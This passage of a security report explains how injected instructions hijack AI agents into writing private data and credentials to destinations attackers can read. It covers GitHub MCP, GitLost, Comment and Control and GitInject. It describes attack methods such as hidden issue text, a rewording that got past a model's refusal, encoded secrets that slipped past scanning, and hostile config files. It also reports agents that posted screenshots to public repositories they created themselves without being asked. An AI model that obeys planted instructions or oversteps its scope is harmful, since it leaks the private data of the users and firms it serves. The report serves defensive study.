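# Hijacked AI agents that write stolen data where an attacker can read it

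## How stolen data leaves through an agent's own writing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, often several in a row. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text for its user, an agent can search a mailbox, open a file, edit a page or file a bug report, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Companies use agents to sort email, review code, answer customers and keep records up to date, and nearly all of that work involves both reading and writing.

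An attacker who gets text in front of an agent can sometimes make it copy private data to a place the attacker can read, such as a public code page, a support ticket, a shared document or an email. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the data leaves through a tool the agent has permission to use, on a service the organisation trusts.

### Agents, connectors and planted instructions

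To read or act in an outside service such as GitHub, Gmail or Notion, an agent needs software called a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents, and are called MCP servers. Each server lists its tools, and each tool performs one operation with defined inputs, such as sending a given text to a given email address. The agent's language model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and this request is called a tool call. The MCP documentation describes tools as controlled by the model, though an application can show its user an approval dialog before a call goes through. The specification requires applications to get the user's consent before any tool runs, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

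Some tools only read. A write tool creates, changes or sends something, and the thing or address it writes to is its destination.

Suppose a furniture maker gets timber bids from four sawmills, and the purchasing manager asks her agent to compare them and note the delivery dates. The agent is connected to the firm's online workspace, which holds the bids and a delivery page for each sawmill. Each sawmill has guest access to its own page so that the two sides can settle dates there. One sawmill has added a paragraph in white type at the foot of its bid, telling the agent to collect the competing prices and add them to that sawmill's delivery page. The manager wouldn't notice the paragraph, but the agent receives it like any other text. If the agent complies, the sawmill's staff can open their page and read their rivals' prices.

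*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions in outside content gaining influence over an agent although the source of that content has no authority to direct it. Unlike in a direct injection, where the user is the attacker, the user here is innocent and the attacker need not be present when the agent runs. A hijacked agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions under its user's authority.

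Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can follow an attacker's instructions because the user's request and the web page or email it concerns reach the model joined into one sequence. The model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A model that refuses an injected instruction once may comply the next time. Vendors have worked hard since then to make models refuse these instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test by an outside firm in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models inside its coding agent. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wanted more independent confirmation before he believed it.

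### The three conditions, and why a write tool is enough

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could have influenced), and the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The timber agent meets all three conditions because it has the prices, reads a bid written by an outsider, and writes to a page that the outsider can open.

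An agent can meet the last condition without connecting to an unfamiliar server. Readers tend to underrate this condition because "communicate outward" suggests such a connection, and most of Willison's own examples are of that kind: a call to an outside API, an image that loads from another site, a link for the user to click. But he also counts the pull request, a proposed change to a software project, which anyone can read if the project is public. GitHub's official MCP server could read strangers' bug reports, open private code and file pull requests, so it supplied the whole trifecta by itself, as Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

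Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which is based on the trifecta, says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. The third property, in the diagram that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, is that the agent can "change state or communicate externally". That wording covers any write, even if nobody outside can see the result. The rule is broader than Willison's because Meta also wants to prevent damage, such as an agent deleting files on a stranger's orders.

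An agent's write actions can still leak data after its web access has been restricted. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting, meant for people who handle sensitive data, that limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It also advises administrators not to enable write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the side effects. OpenAI rates write actions with limited visibility as a medium risk, acceptable only when the organisation trusts everyone who can see the result. It rates read actions as less likely to let data out, though they may still be how the agent obtains that data.

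### Fetching and writing

An agent can leak data by fetching something as well as by writing something, and the two leave different traces.

In a fetch, the data travels inside a request to the attacker's server. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a working example in which the experimenters published a blog post made up of an encyclopedia passage and a hidden instruction. An agent that read the post during a routine web search then looked up sensitive company data and requested an address on the experimenters' server, with the data added to the end of the address. The server logged every request, so the experimenters received the data regardless of what page the server returned.

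Researchers keep finding variations. Willison's collection includes attacks in which a PDF led Notion's agent to put a client list into a web search and a Salesforce agent placed customer data in the address of an image. In July 2026 he described an attack on Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude, which refused to open addresses that the model had made up. A researcher, Ayush Paul, got around this restriction by building a site of nested links, one for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent spelled out its user's name by clicking through them. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

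Such repairs are possible because a fetch must eventually contact a machine the attacker controls, and a vendor can restrict which machines an agent contacts. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

In a write, the agent saves the stolen data on a service where its user already has an account, and the attacker later reads it there. The agent never contacts the attacker. The furniture maker's network connects to the workspace provider, as it does all day, and the sawmill's network connects to the provider separately.

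A filter that works by destination therefore has no basis for blocking the transfer. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, described this kind of cover well before agents were in wide use. Its *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) notes that computers on a network probably already communicate with popular services, that firewall rules may already allow the traffic, and that the services usually encrypt it. The catalogue's examples include the hacking group APT28, which moved stolen data out through Google Drive.

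Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with a list of permitted sites. The filter checks the site's name and does not look inside encrypted connections, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that permitting a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for data to leave. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Tools from MCP servers fall under separate permission rules, so a write through one of them may not pass through this filter.

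Decrypting the traffic would help up to a point, because software could then search the text of the agent's edit for prices. But the request names the page to update and doesn't show who can open it, so it looks much like an edit the manager might have made herself.

Occasionally an attack combines the two routes. Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. Only the user could read the message, but it could contain images hosted on outside sites. When the user opened it, their mail program requested those images, and the requests passed data to the attacker.

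### Plant, read, collect, write, pick up

Stealing data through an agent's writing takes five steps. The attacker first plants instructions somewhere the agent is likely to look, which usually requires no more access than outsiders normally have. Anyone can email a company, a bidder can send a bid, and anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug on a public project. Both the exploit in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) and the more recent one in Levi's *GitLost* began with a bug report of this kind.

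Then a user makes an ordinary request that leads the agent to read what the attacker planted. The attacker does not choose when this happens and may never learn when it did.

The agent then collects the data, using its user's access. The attacker does not need to know where the prices are, because the agent can find them. Sometimes the agent does not need to search. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which an agent does a customer's online banking, and the injected instructions target personal data it has already seen during that work.

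The agent then writes the stolen data out through a tool call. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how the data is put in the call's inputs and leaves as part of an apparently legitimate action, such as sending an email, editing a document, updating a customer record or generating an image. The call is the organisation's last chance to stop the theft. An attentive user might refuse it, or an information flow control rule might block it by comparing what the agent has read with who can read the destination.

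Last, the attacker opens the page or inbox and reads the data. The attacker can do this at any time until somebody removes the text.

MITRE's definition, in which the data goes to a location that the adversary controls, is too narrow for many thefts by writing. The furniture maker owns and controls the sawmill's delivery page, and could delete it or withdraw the sawmill's access at any time. The sawmill only needs to be in the page's audience, meaning everyone who can read it now or will be able to after a change in its sharing settings. A destination is attacker-readable if its audience includes the attacker, and it can be anything from a public website to a page with two readers.

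### Four kinds of attacker-readable destination

What a defender would have to check before allowing an agent to write to a destination depends on how an attacker could read what is written there.

| Destination | How the attacker reads it | Where the rival prices would go |
|---|---|---|
| Public to all | Opens it as anyone could | A page on the open web |
| Shared with the attacker | Logs in as a customer or guest | The sawmill's delivery page |
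| Delivered to the attacker's address | Waits for it to arrive | An email to the sawmill |
| Held in an account the attacker owns | Logs in as the owner | A file uploaded to the sawmill's own workspace account |

An organisation can list its public pages and forbid agents to write to them, but an agent can create new ones. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports findings by the security firm Glow Labs about developers at more than 300 organisations. These developers had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a screen design worked. GitHub accepts image uploads to a pull request only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots to public repositories instead. When Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, the agent could not attach its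 screenshots to the private project, so it created a new public repository to hold them.

No attacker was involved in any of this. The agents leaked the data by accident while trying to finish the job. Still, the leak shows how little a hijacker would have to add, and how easily such a write goes unnoticed. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent on an employee's laptop put billing records into a public repository under the employee's personal account, outside the company's GitHub organisation. The security team missed it, and the images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company.

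A check for public pages won't catch a shared destination, because nothing there is public. The workspace may even label the delivery page private. OpenAI's advice about limited visibility applies to this case, and following it requires knowing every customer and guest who can open the page.

A delivered message is simpler in one respect, because the tool call contains the recipient's address. In the banking scenario, the injected instructions have the agent email the customer's details to an address the attacker controls, and a rule that allowed only known recipients would block that email. That rule would not protect the furniture maker if its agent had good reason to write to all four sawmills.

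The attacker's own account is the hardest of the four to spot from the network. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examined the feature that lets Claude run code. By default the code could reach only a short list of sites, which included Anthropic's own API. The blogger planted instructions in a document, and they made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's credential. The file, which could be as large as 30 megabytes, then appeared in the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the blogger's report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that this had been a mistake and that such flaws do qualify. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) relayed in January that the security firm PromptArmor had used the same method against another Anthropic product.

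In both cases the filter worked as intended and the data went only to an approved site, but the site's name did not show whose account was receiving the file. Embrace The Red proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which moves the check from the service's address to the account.

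## Private repository contents posted on public GitHub pages

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Only people the owner has let in can read a private repository, but anyone on the internet can read a public one, including its issues and pull requests. Issues are numbered discussion threads that users open to report bugs or make requests, and replies appear as comments.

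An attacker can use one public repository both to plant instructions and to pick up the stolen data. Security researchers have shown this in detail twice, in May 2025 with an agent on a user's own computer and in July 2026 with an agent that starts automatically when something happens in a repository.

### The 2025 connector exploit

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, ran its test with GitHub's official MCP server. The server gives an agent access to the repositories covered by its user's token, the credential that the agent presents to GitHub. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat application, and used Claude 4 Opus as the model. Their demonstration account had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects and details about the user.

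Invariant Labs then opened an issue on the Pacman repository, written to sound like a suggestion from an admirer who thought the game's author deserved more recognition. In it, they asked for a passage about the author, compiled from the README files (the introductory text at the front of a repository) of all the author's GitHub repositories. They also claimed that the author didn't care about privacy, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

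The researchers, playing the user, then asked Claude only to look at the open issues in the public Pacman repository, as a maintainer might. Claude reached the planted issue, read the user's private repositories and posted what it found in a pull request on the Pacman repository. Anyone could then read about the user's salary, plan to move to South America and private projects, including one called Jupiter Star.

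Claude Desktop by default asks its user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the theft. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that many people have chosen "always allow" and no longer watch what the agent does. They offer no figures, and DevClass describes the claim as a suspicion.

The exploit shows that the attack can work on a prepared account, but not how often, because the researchers published one successful run without a count of failed attempts. They say that any agent using the GitHub server is exposed, whatever model it runs on, but their experiments focused on Claude Desktop. They also say that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but they give no numbers. Their choice of model makes the result more significant, because a fairly crude injection worked on Claude 4 Opus, which was only days old and which Anthropic had trained heavily for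 safety.

### Why GitHub had no bug to fix

Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, a harmful sequence of tool calls set off by an indirect prompt injection. In the Pacman case, the user had given the agent authority to make every call. The agent read an issue on the user's public project, read files in the user's private repositories, and opened a pull request on the public project. Each of these actions is routine, but together they caused harm because the agent put text from the private files into the public pull request.

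The company contrasts this with tool poisoning, an older attack in which the connector itself is hostile and has instructions hidden in a tool's description. Users can avoid tool poisoning by installing only connectors from reputable sources, but that doesn't help against a toxic agent flow, which can run through a connector that GitHub wrote and that works as GitHub intended.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say the problem is architectural and GitHub cannot solve it alone by patching its server. The server receives a request with a valid token and carries it out. It has no access to the conversation that led the model to make the request, so it cannot distinguish a pull request the user wanted from one the model opened because of instructions in a stranger's issue.

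That explains well why there was no defect to repair, but it somewhat understates what a server can do. GitHub could have made its server withhold text written by strangers. Soon after the disclosure, somebody proposed a filter that would show the agent only issues, pull requests and comments from people with permission to change the project's code. Open projects depend on bug reports from people they don't know, and DevClass called the idea interesting but crude because it would hide many useful contributions.

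The better reason to look beyond GitHub is that agents also use other connectors. If the hostile instructions arrive by email, or the stolen code leaves through a shared Notion page, GitHub's server handles only part of the flow. The application that runs the agent handles all of it, so a rule there could link what the agent reads to what it writes. Invariant Labs sells software for that layer and recommended it in the same post, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion still seems right, though DevClass noted that such products are not a complete fix either.

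### Would a token for one repository have stopped it?

A simpler objection is that the user gave the agent too much access. The day after the disclosure, BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advised people to limit an assistant to the repositories it needs and never to give it access to all of them.

This objection is correct for the Pacman exploit. The user wanted help with the issues of one public project, so a token limited to that project would have been enough. The planted issue might still have hijacked the agent, but the agent would have had no private files to read. Invariant Labs doesn't dispute this, and its first recommendation was to restrict an agent to the repositories it needs.

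People set up a connector once and then use it for many tasks. A developer who works on both private code and a public project must either create a token that covers both or switch tokens when changing projects. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this kind of use and suggested a software rule that lets an agent work with any repository, but only one per session.

Some jobs also need access to two repositories. Suppose a company publishes a software library and uses it in a private product. A developer might ask the agent to check whether a bug reported in the library also affects the product, and then to answer the report. The agent's token would have to let it read the private code and write in the public thread. A token can restrict which repositories the agent may open and which kinds of action it may take, but a token that allows both of these actions cannot prevent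 the agent from copying private code into its public reply.

The narrow token therefore fully prevents the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, but it doesn't protect the developer with the library from the same attack. It is hard to say how many users resemble that developer, but a single broad token is convenient, so probably many more people are exposed than need one.

### GitLost and the agent with nobody at the keyboard

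GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a prepared job when something happens in a repository. For example, it can run tests when a programmer submits new code. In February 2026 GitHub began to preview Agentic Workflows, which let an AI agent do the job. A team writes the agent's instructions in plain English in a text file, and a GitHub program converts the file into an ordinary Actions job. The agent then carries out the instructions each time the chosen event occurs. It can run on Claude, GitHub's Copilot or models from other companies.

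Sasi Levi, who leads research at the firm Noma Security, and his colleagues tested how such an agent would handle untrusted text. The workflow they tested started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply through a tool called add-comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Noma ran this vulnerable workflow in its own repositories, not a real organisation's, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) makes clear. Noma and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* both say the firm "discovered" the workflow, which could give the impression that it was found running at a company.

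The issue was written as a note from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting, and it listed three requests. The first asked for a colour change on a login page. The second asked about the README in the public repository, which the agent could answer without revealing private information. The third asked about the same file in a private repository called testlocal. The agent drafted a reply to all three, and the workflow posted it as a comment under the public issue.

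The leaked file contained only a heading with the repository's name and one line describing it as a developer's local test. The method did not depend on the file being short or unimportant, and the agent could have read any other file its credentials covered.

The trigger is a small obstacle for a real attacker, because an outsider can open the issue but normally has to wait for the project's staff or software to assign it. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the test issue, but according to another account of Levi's demonstration, the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. A workflow that started as soon as an issue was opened would remove the wait.

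### How a reworded request got past the guardrail

According to Expert Insights, the model at first refused the question about the private file, but answered when the researchers put a single linking word in front of it, of the kind that introduces one more item. Levi found the wording by trying one variation after another, as an attacker would. He thinks the word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. The request now looked like a continuation of the current task rather than a new and suspicious instruction.

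This is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess about a model's inner workings, and it leaves open which of GitHub's protections failed. Agentic Workflows includes a separate threat-detection step, which scans what the agent proposes to publish. Levi's talk of refusing fits the agent's own model better than this scanner, which some coverage assumed the linking word had fooled. The scanner runs afterwards and examines the proposed comment; it does not answer questions, so it has none to refuse. It may have let the comment through because two harmless lines from a README contain no password or key and look like part of any helpful reply.

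Accounts also differ on which model was used. Expert Insights describes Copilot processing the issue, but the workflow file that Levi's team published specifies Claude Opus 4.6. The file is better evidence for the published run, though Noma may well have tried both.

Whichever layer failed, an attacker could repeat Noma's search in private. Anyone who can create an Agentic Workflow can recreate the target's setup in their own account and try phrasings there until one works. The target would then see only the final version, an ordinary-looking note about a login page.

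### Who gave the agent access to the private repository?

Several developers who read Levi's proof of concept replied that it did not show a vulnerability in GitHub. The researchers had created a personal access token with access to their private repositories and given it to an agent that answered questions from the public. One reader compared this to running strangers' code in an automated job that has access to the company's secrets, a mistake people were making long before AI agents.

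By default, a GitHub workflow cannot read other repositories and needs a token with access to them, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The permissions declared in Noma's workflow file were read-only and covered only the repository in which the workflow ran, so the researchers had to supply a token with wider access separately.

Noma had to create the condition it was testing, as any demonstration does, but the condition is plausible. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* tells companies how to authenticate workflows that read private repositories and post comments in others. An agent that sorts bug reports will often do it better if it can look at related code, and one credential for the whole organisation is easier to manage than fifty narrow ones. Nobody seems to know how many organisations have combined such a credential with a workflow that reacts to public issues,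 and Noma could not have found out by testing its own account.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* quotes a technology executive, Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that the private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, and that it held because every reader was a human employee. That goes a little too far, since the private setting did keep outsiders from opening testlocal, and still does. But the setting has never controlled what readers do with the files afterwards. Companies could rely on their employees not to share private code with strangers who asked for it.

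The attack also depends on the agent reading text from strangers, a condition that has received less attention. On 17 March 2026 GitHub changed the default for Agentic Workflows so that in a public repository the agent's GitHub connector passes on only content with an "approved" level of trust, which a stranger's issue would presumably not reach. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March announced the change. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March reported that GitHub had closed a gap that had exempted public repositories when a workflow signed in as a GitHub App, an alternative to a personal token.

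Noma's compiled workflow contains this guard, but GitHub's software sets the trust level when the workflow runs, so the file doesn't show what the guard let through. The researchers owned the repositories they tested, so the guard might have treated their issue as trusted. Or the issue's text may have reached the agent by a route that bypassed the connector. Levi's claim that an attacker only needs to be able to open an issue depends on which of these happened. Repeating the test from an unrelated account with the default settings would help check the claim.

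An organisation would thus have been exposed to GitLost if it had a workflow that reacted to issues in a public repository, gave the agent a credential with access to private repositories, let it comment publicly without a person's approval, and had a trust setting that let in text from outsiders. A team could make the first three choices for sensible reasons, at different times, without anyone considering them together.

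### What GitHub did, and whether anyone has used the attack

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing it, and GitHub knew that publication was coming, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). GitHub released no code fix at the time, and the flaw received no CVE number, the standard identifier for known vulnerabilities. Levi's team had proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added it when the story broke, and did not respond to questions from the news site The Register. GitHub may have left the note out because its documentation already told users, as one of the critics pointed out, to limit a workflow to the minimum set of repositories.

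GitHub has done more in the product itself. On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, it merged a code change, GitHub's *feat* (2026), that lets teams opt out of default limits on moving data from private to public repositories. Despite the timing, GitLost may not have prompted the change, because GitHub described it as completing a specification it had already written.

*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported that no one had confirmed a real attack by 7 September 2026, two months after the disclosure. This is mildly reassuring, because such a theft leaves a comment in a public thread and a record of the workflow's run, so a victim has a fair chance of finding it. But a large project can have thousands of threads that nobody reads, and a company that found its private code in one might delete the comment and keep quiet. Agentic Workflows is also still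 a preview, and presumably few users have set it up in the dangerous way. The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence that few organisations were exposed than that the attack is hard.

### The two attacks compared

Both attacks begin with instructions planted in a public issue, but they differ at nearly every later step.

| Step | Connector exploit, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
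| What starts the agent | The user asks about open issues | Someone or something assigns the issue |
| How it reaches private files | The token in the user's connector | A wider token added to the workflow |
| Chance for a person to refuse | A prompt for each call, unless set to "always allow" | None in the tested workflow |
| How the data gets out | A pull request | A comment under the attacker's own issue |

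GitLost is easier to repeat than the 2025 attack because it doesn't depend on a user. In the 2025 attack, the attacker had to wait for the owner to make a request, whereas a workflow responds to every event of the chosen kind. An attacker whose first issue fails can read the agent's public reply, change the wording and open another issue.

The choice between a pull request and a comment affects which permissions matter. An agent can't open a pull request through a read-only connector, so that setting would have prevented the Pacman leak. In GitLost the agent's GitHub connector was read-only, and the data still leaked. Under safe outputs, GitHub's design for these workflows, the agent only requests a write and a separate job performs it. That job had permission to post one comment, and that comment leaked the data. A manager who checked the agent's permissions would have found only read access.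 An attacker can also collect data from a comment faster, because GitHub normally notifies the person who opened an issue when somebody replies, and deleting the comment later doesn't recall the notification.

Claude Desktop was working for the owner of the account, who was entitled to see everything in it, while the GitLost agent was answering whoever had written the issue. In the online discussion of Levi's findings, one commenter proposed that an agent should never have permissions that the person dealing with it lacks. Under this rule, an agent that answers public issues could read only what the public can read, and the GitLost attack would fail even if the injection succeeded. The agent would also be less useful, since it could no longer consult private code before replying to a bug report. The rule would not have protected the owner of the Pacman game, because the owner was the person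 dealing with that agent.

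## Credentials posted from automated code review

The GitLost agent leaked a file. An agent that reviews code inside a build pipeline can leak the credentials the pipeline runs on. Working credentials are more useful to an attacker than a private file because the attacker can use them to come back and do more without the agent's help.

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test a program change and prepare it for release. On GitHub, these jobs usually run in Actions, on temporary machines called runners. Many teams have added an agent that reads each new pull request and posts a review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply ready-made components for running their agents this way. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600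 to Google's.

### What the agent holds, and who can start it

GitHub creates a GITHUB_TOKEN for each job so that the job can act on its own repository. The token expires when the job ends, so a thief has to use it quickly. Repository secrets are API keys, passwords and similar values that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows to use. An agent usually needs at least one secret, the API key for its language model, and a thief can use that key until somebody replaces it.

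As with GitLost, the agent runs without a user. A stranger starts the job by opening a pull request or an issue, and anyone who can see the repository can read the agent's comments.

GitHub guards against part of this. Outsiders propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that a fork's pull request starts. But the agent needs one of those secrets, the API key, to call its model. A team that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore has a good reason to use a different trigger, pull_request_target, which does supply the secrets. The protection also doesn't cover jobs that start from an issue or a comment.

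A reusable component could check who triggered it before doing anything. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 reusable components that seemed to involve AI and found such a check in only 21. This overstates the problem, because 301 of the components used no language model and only 160 ran an agent that could act on its own. Even if all 21 were among those 160, about seven in eight of the agents would lack the check. Teams can also add the check to the workflow file themselves.

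### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. He called the method Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the systems attackers use to direct hijacked computers. Guan needed no server of his own because his instructions and the stolen credentials both travelled through GitHub. He began with Anthropic's agent and then tested others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

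| Agent | Where Guan put the instructions | Where the credentials came out | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Review comment and job log | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Public issue comment | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden part of an issue | File in a new pull request | $500 |

Anthropic's component copied the pull request's title into the agent's prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. The agent ran the commands Guan had put in the title, and their output included the project's Anthropic API key and its GITHUB_TOKEN. The component then posted this output as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which Guan considers a stealthier way to steal them because maintainers rarely read logs and nothing shows in the pull request's conversation.

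The Copilot agent instead works on an issue that someone assigns to it and opens a pull request with its solution. Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer who assigned the issue would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub had added three protections on the runner, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them. Secret scanning, which looks for text in the format of known credentials, missed them because the agent had encoded them. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub because the agent needs them to submit its work. The file it submitted contained four credentials once decoded.

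Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said its component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information. He also told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had only added warnings to its agent's instructions, without changing its tools. His view that the attack on Anthropic's component still works in principle is a well-founded prediction, but he hadn't tried a full bypass of the fix.

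GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue. Guan then used Copilot's own code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid a bounty, but still called the problem an architectural limitation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so a team running an older version had no official notice that it was vulnerable.

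### How many workflows are exposed

Guan and the Johns Hopkins group followed the blog post with a large search, also called *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They collected 112,568 workflow files from 55,684 active repositories and reported that they could hijack 4,174 of them. They ran copies of the workflows in private test repositories with fake secrets, and counted credential theft as successful only if a fake secret appeared somewhere an attacker could see it. The agent leaked credentials in all nine GitHub projects they list as examples, one of which maintains example servers for the Model Context Protocol.

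Wang and colleagues found a much smaller number, 496 exploitable cases across 13,392 workflows that use AI. The two teams studied different workflows, and their methods also differed. Fendley and colleagues used software that rewrote the attack after each failure, while Wang and colleagues traced how a stranger's text could reach an agent or the steps after it. Wang's team also counted cases where the attacker could only influence something minor, such as the labels on an issue. Fendley and colleagues' 4,174 may include workflows that a maintainer has to start, because their definition allowed for that. Neither number is a good estimate of how many projects a stranger could steal credentials from without help, but both suggest at least hundreds.

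At least one real attack has also occurred in this area, against the coding agent Cline. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis by the security firm Snyk, which found that the attack began with instructions in an issue. It then tampered with GitHub's build cache, a store of files that jobs reuse, and so reached the job that publishes releases. Cline's own post-mortem, which Isbarov and colleagues cite, concerns an unauthorised release of its command-line program on 17 February 2026. The attack shows how far an injected issue can reach into a pipeline, though it went through the cache rather than a posted comment.

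### Testing on live repositories

Guan showed that each attack can work, but not how often. Isbarov and colleagues tested this more systematically with GitInject, software they first published in June 2026 and have since revised. For each run, GitInject creates a public repository with a workflow and its secrets, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for the job to finish, checks what happened, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and acted as both attacker and victim.

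The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times, with no maintainer approving the runs. The table counts an attack as successful if it worked on at least one of the models tested.

| Aim of the attack | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
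| Steal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Make the review overlook a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tried | 5 of 6 |
| List private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not tried | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

Every combination on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. The researchers calculated that five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, so a combination that failed every time might still work for a stranger who keeps opening pull requests.

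The researchers switched Google's workflow to pull_request_target because a pull request from a fork would otherwise have got no API key. They left the Claude and Codex workflows on the ordinary trigger and don't explain how those agents got their keys if the pull requests came from forks. If the requests came from inside the test repositories, the same attack might fail for an outsider because the agent would never start.

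### Why a configuration file worked better than a message

Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in each project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex or GEMINI.md for Gemini. Project owners use these files to explain how to run the tests or which conventions to follow, so the agent's software loads them as the owner's guidance.

A review job begins with a checkout, which copies the project onto the runner, and in these workflows the copy includes the proposed change. A stranger can therefore give the agent instructions for reviewing their pull request by adding a CLAUDE.md to it. The agent reads the file as the owner's guidance, although nobody on the project has accepted the change.

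In the GitInject attacks, such a file told the agent to find a credential and include it in its review. By default, the checkout step saves GITHUB_TOKEN inside the project copy, where the agent can read it.

Text in an issue or a pull request's description reaches the model as part of the task, with less authority than a configuration file. Six of the nine models refused every request placed there, except in the attack that runs up the owner's bill, which only asks the agent to keep working. Seven of the nine followed instructions in a configuration file. The clearest comparison is for Google's API key. Each of the three Gemini models revealed the key in none of five runs when the request was in the pull request's description, and in all five when the same request was in GEMINI.md.

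The result doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording. Ten rewordings of two attacks all worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the configuration file and all failed from the description. Both attacks also worked from the file in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, which host code much as GitHub does. On Hugging Face, the token-stealing attack worked from the description too, perhaps because the agent there doesn't treat the two sources differently.

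Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed them. Each model faced only two such attacks, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. Still, a team can't assume that its next model upgrade will solve the problem. To resist, a model has to detect a problem in a file that its own software presents as trustworthy.

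### Failed attacks, and one that listed private repositories

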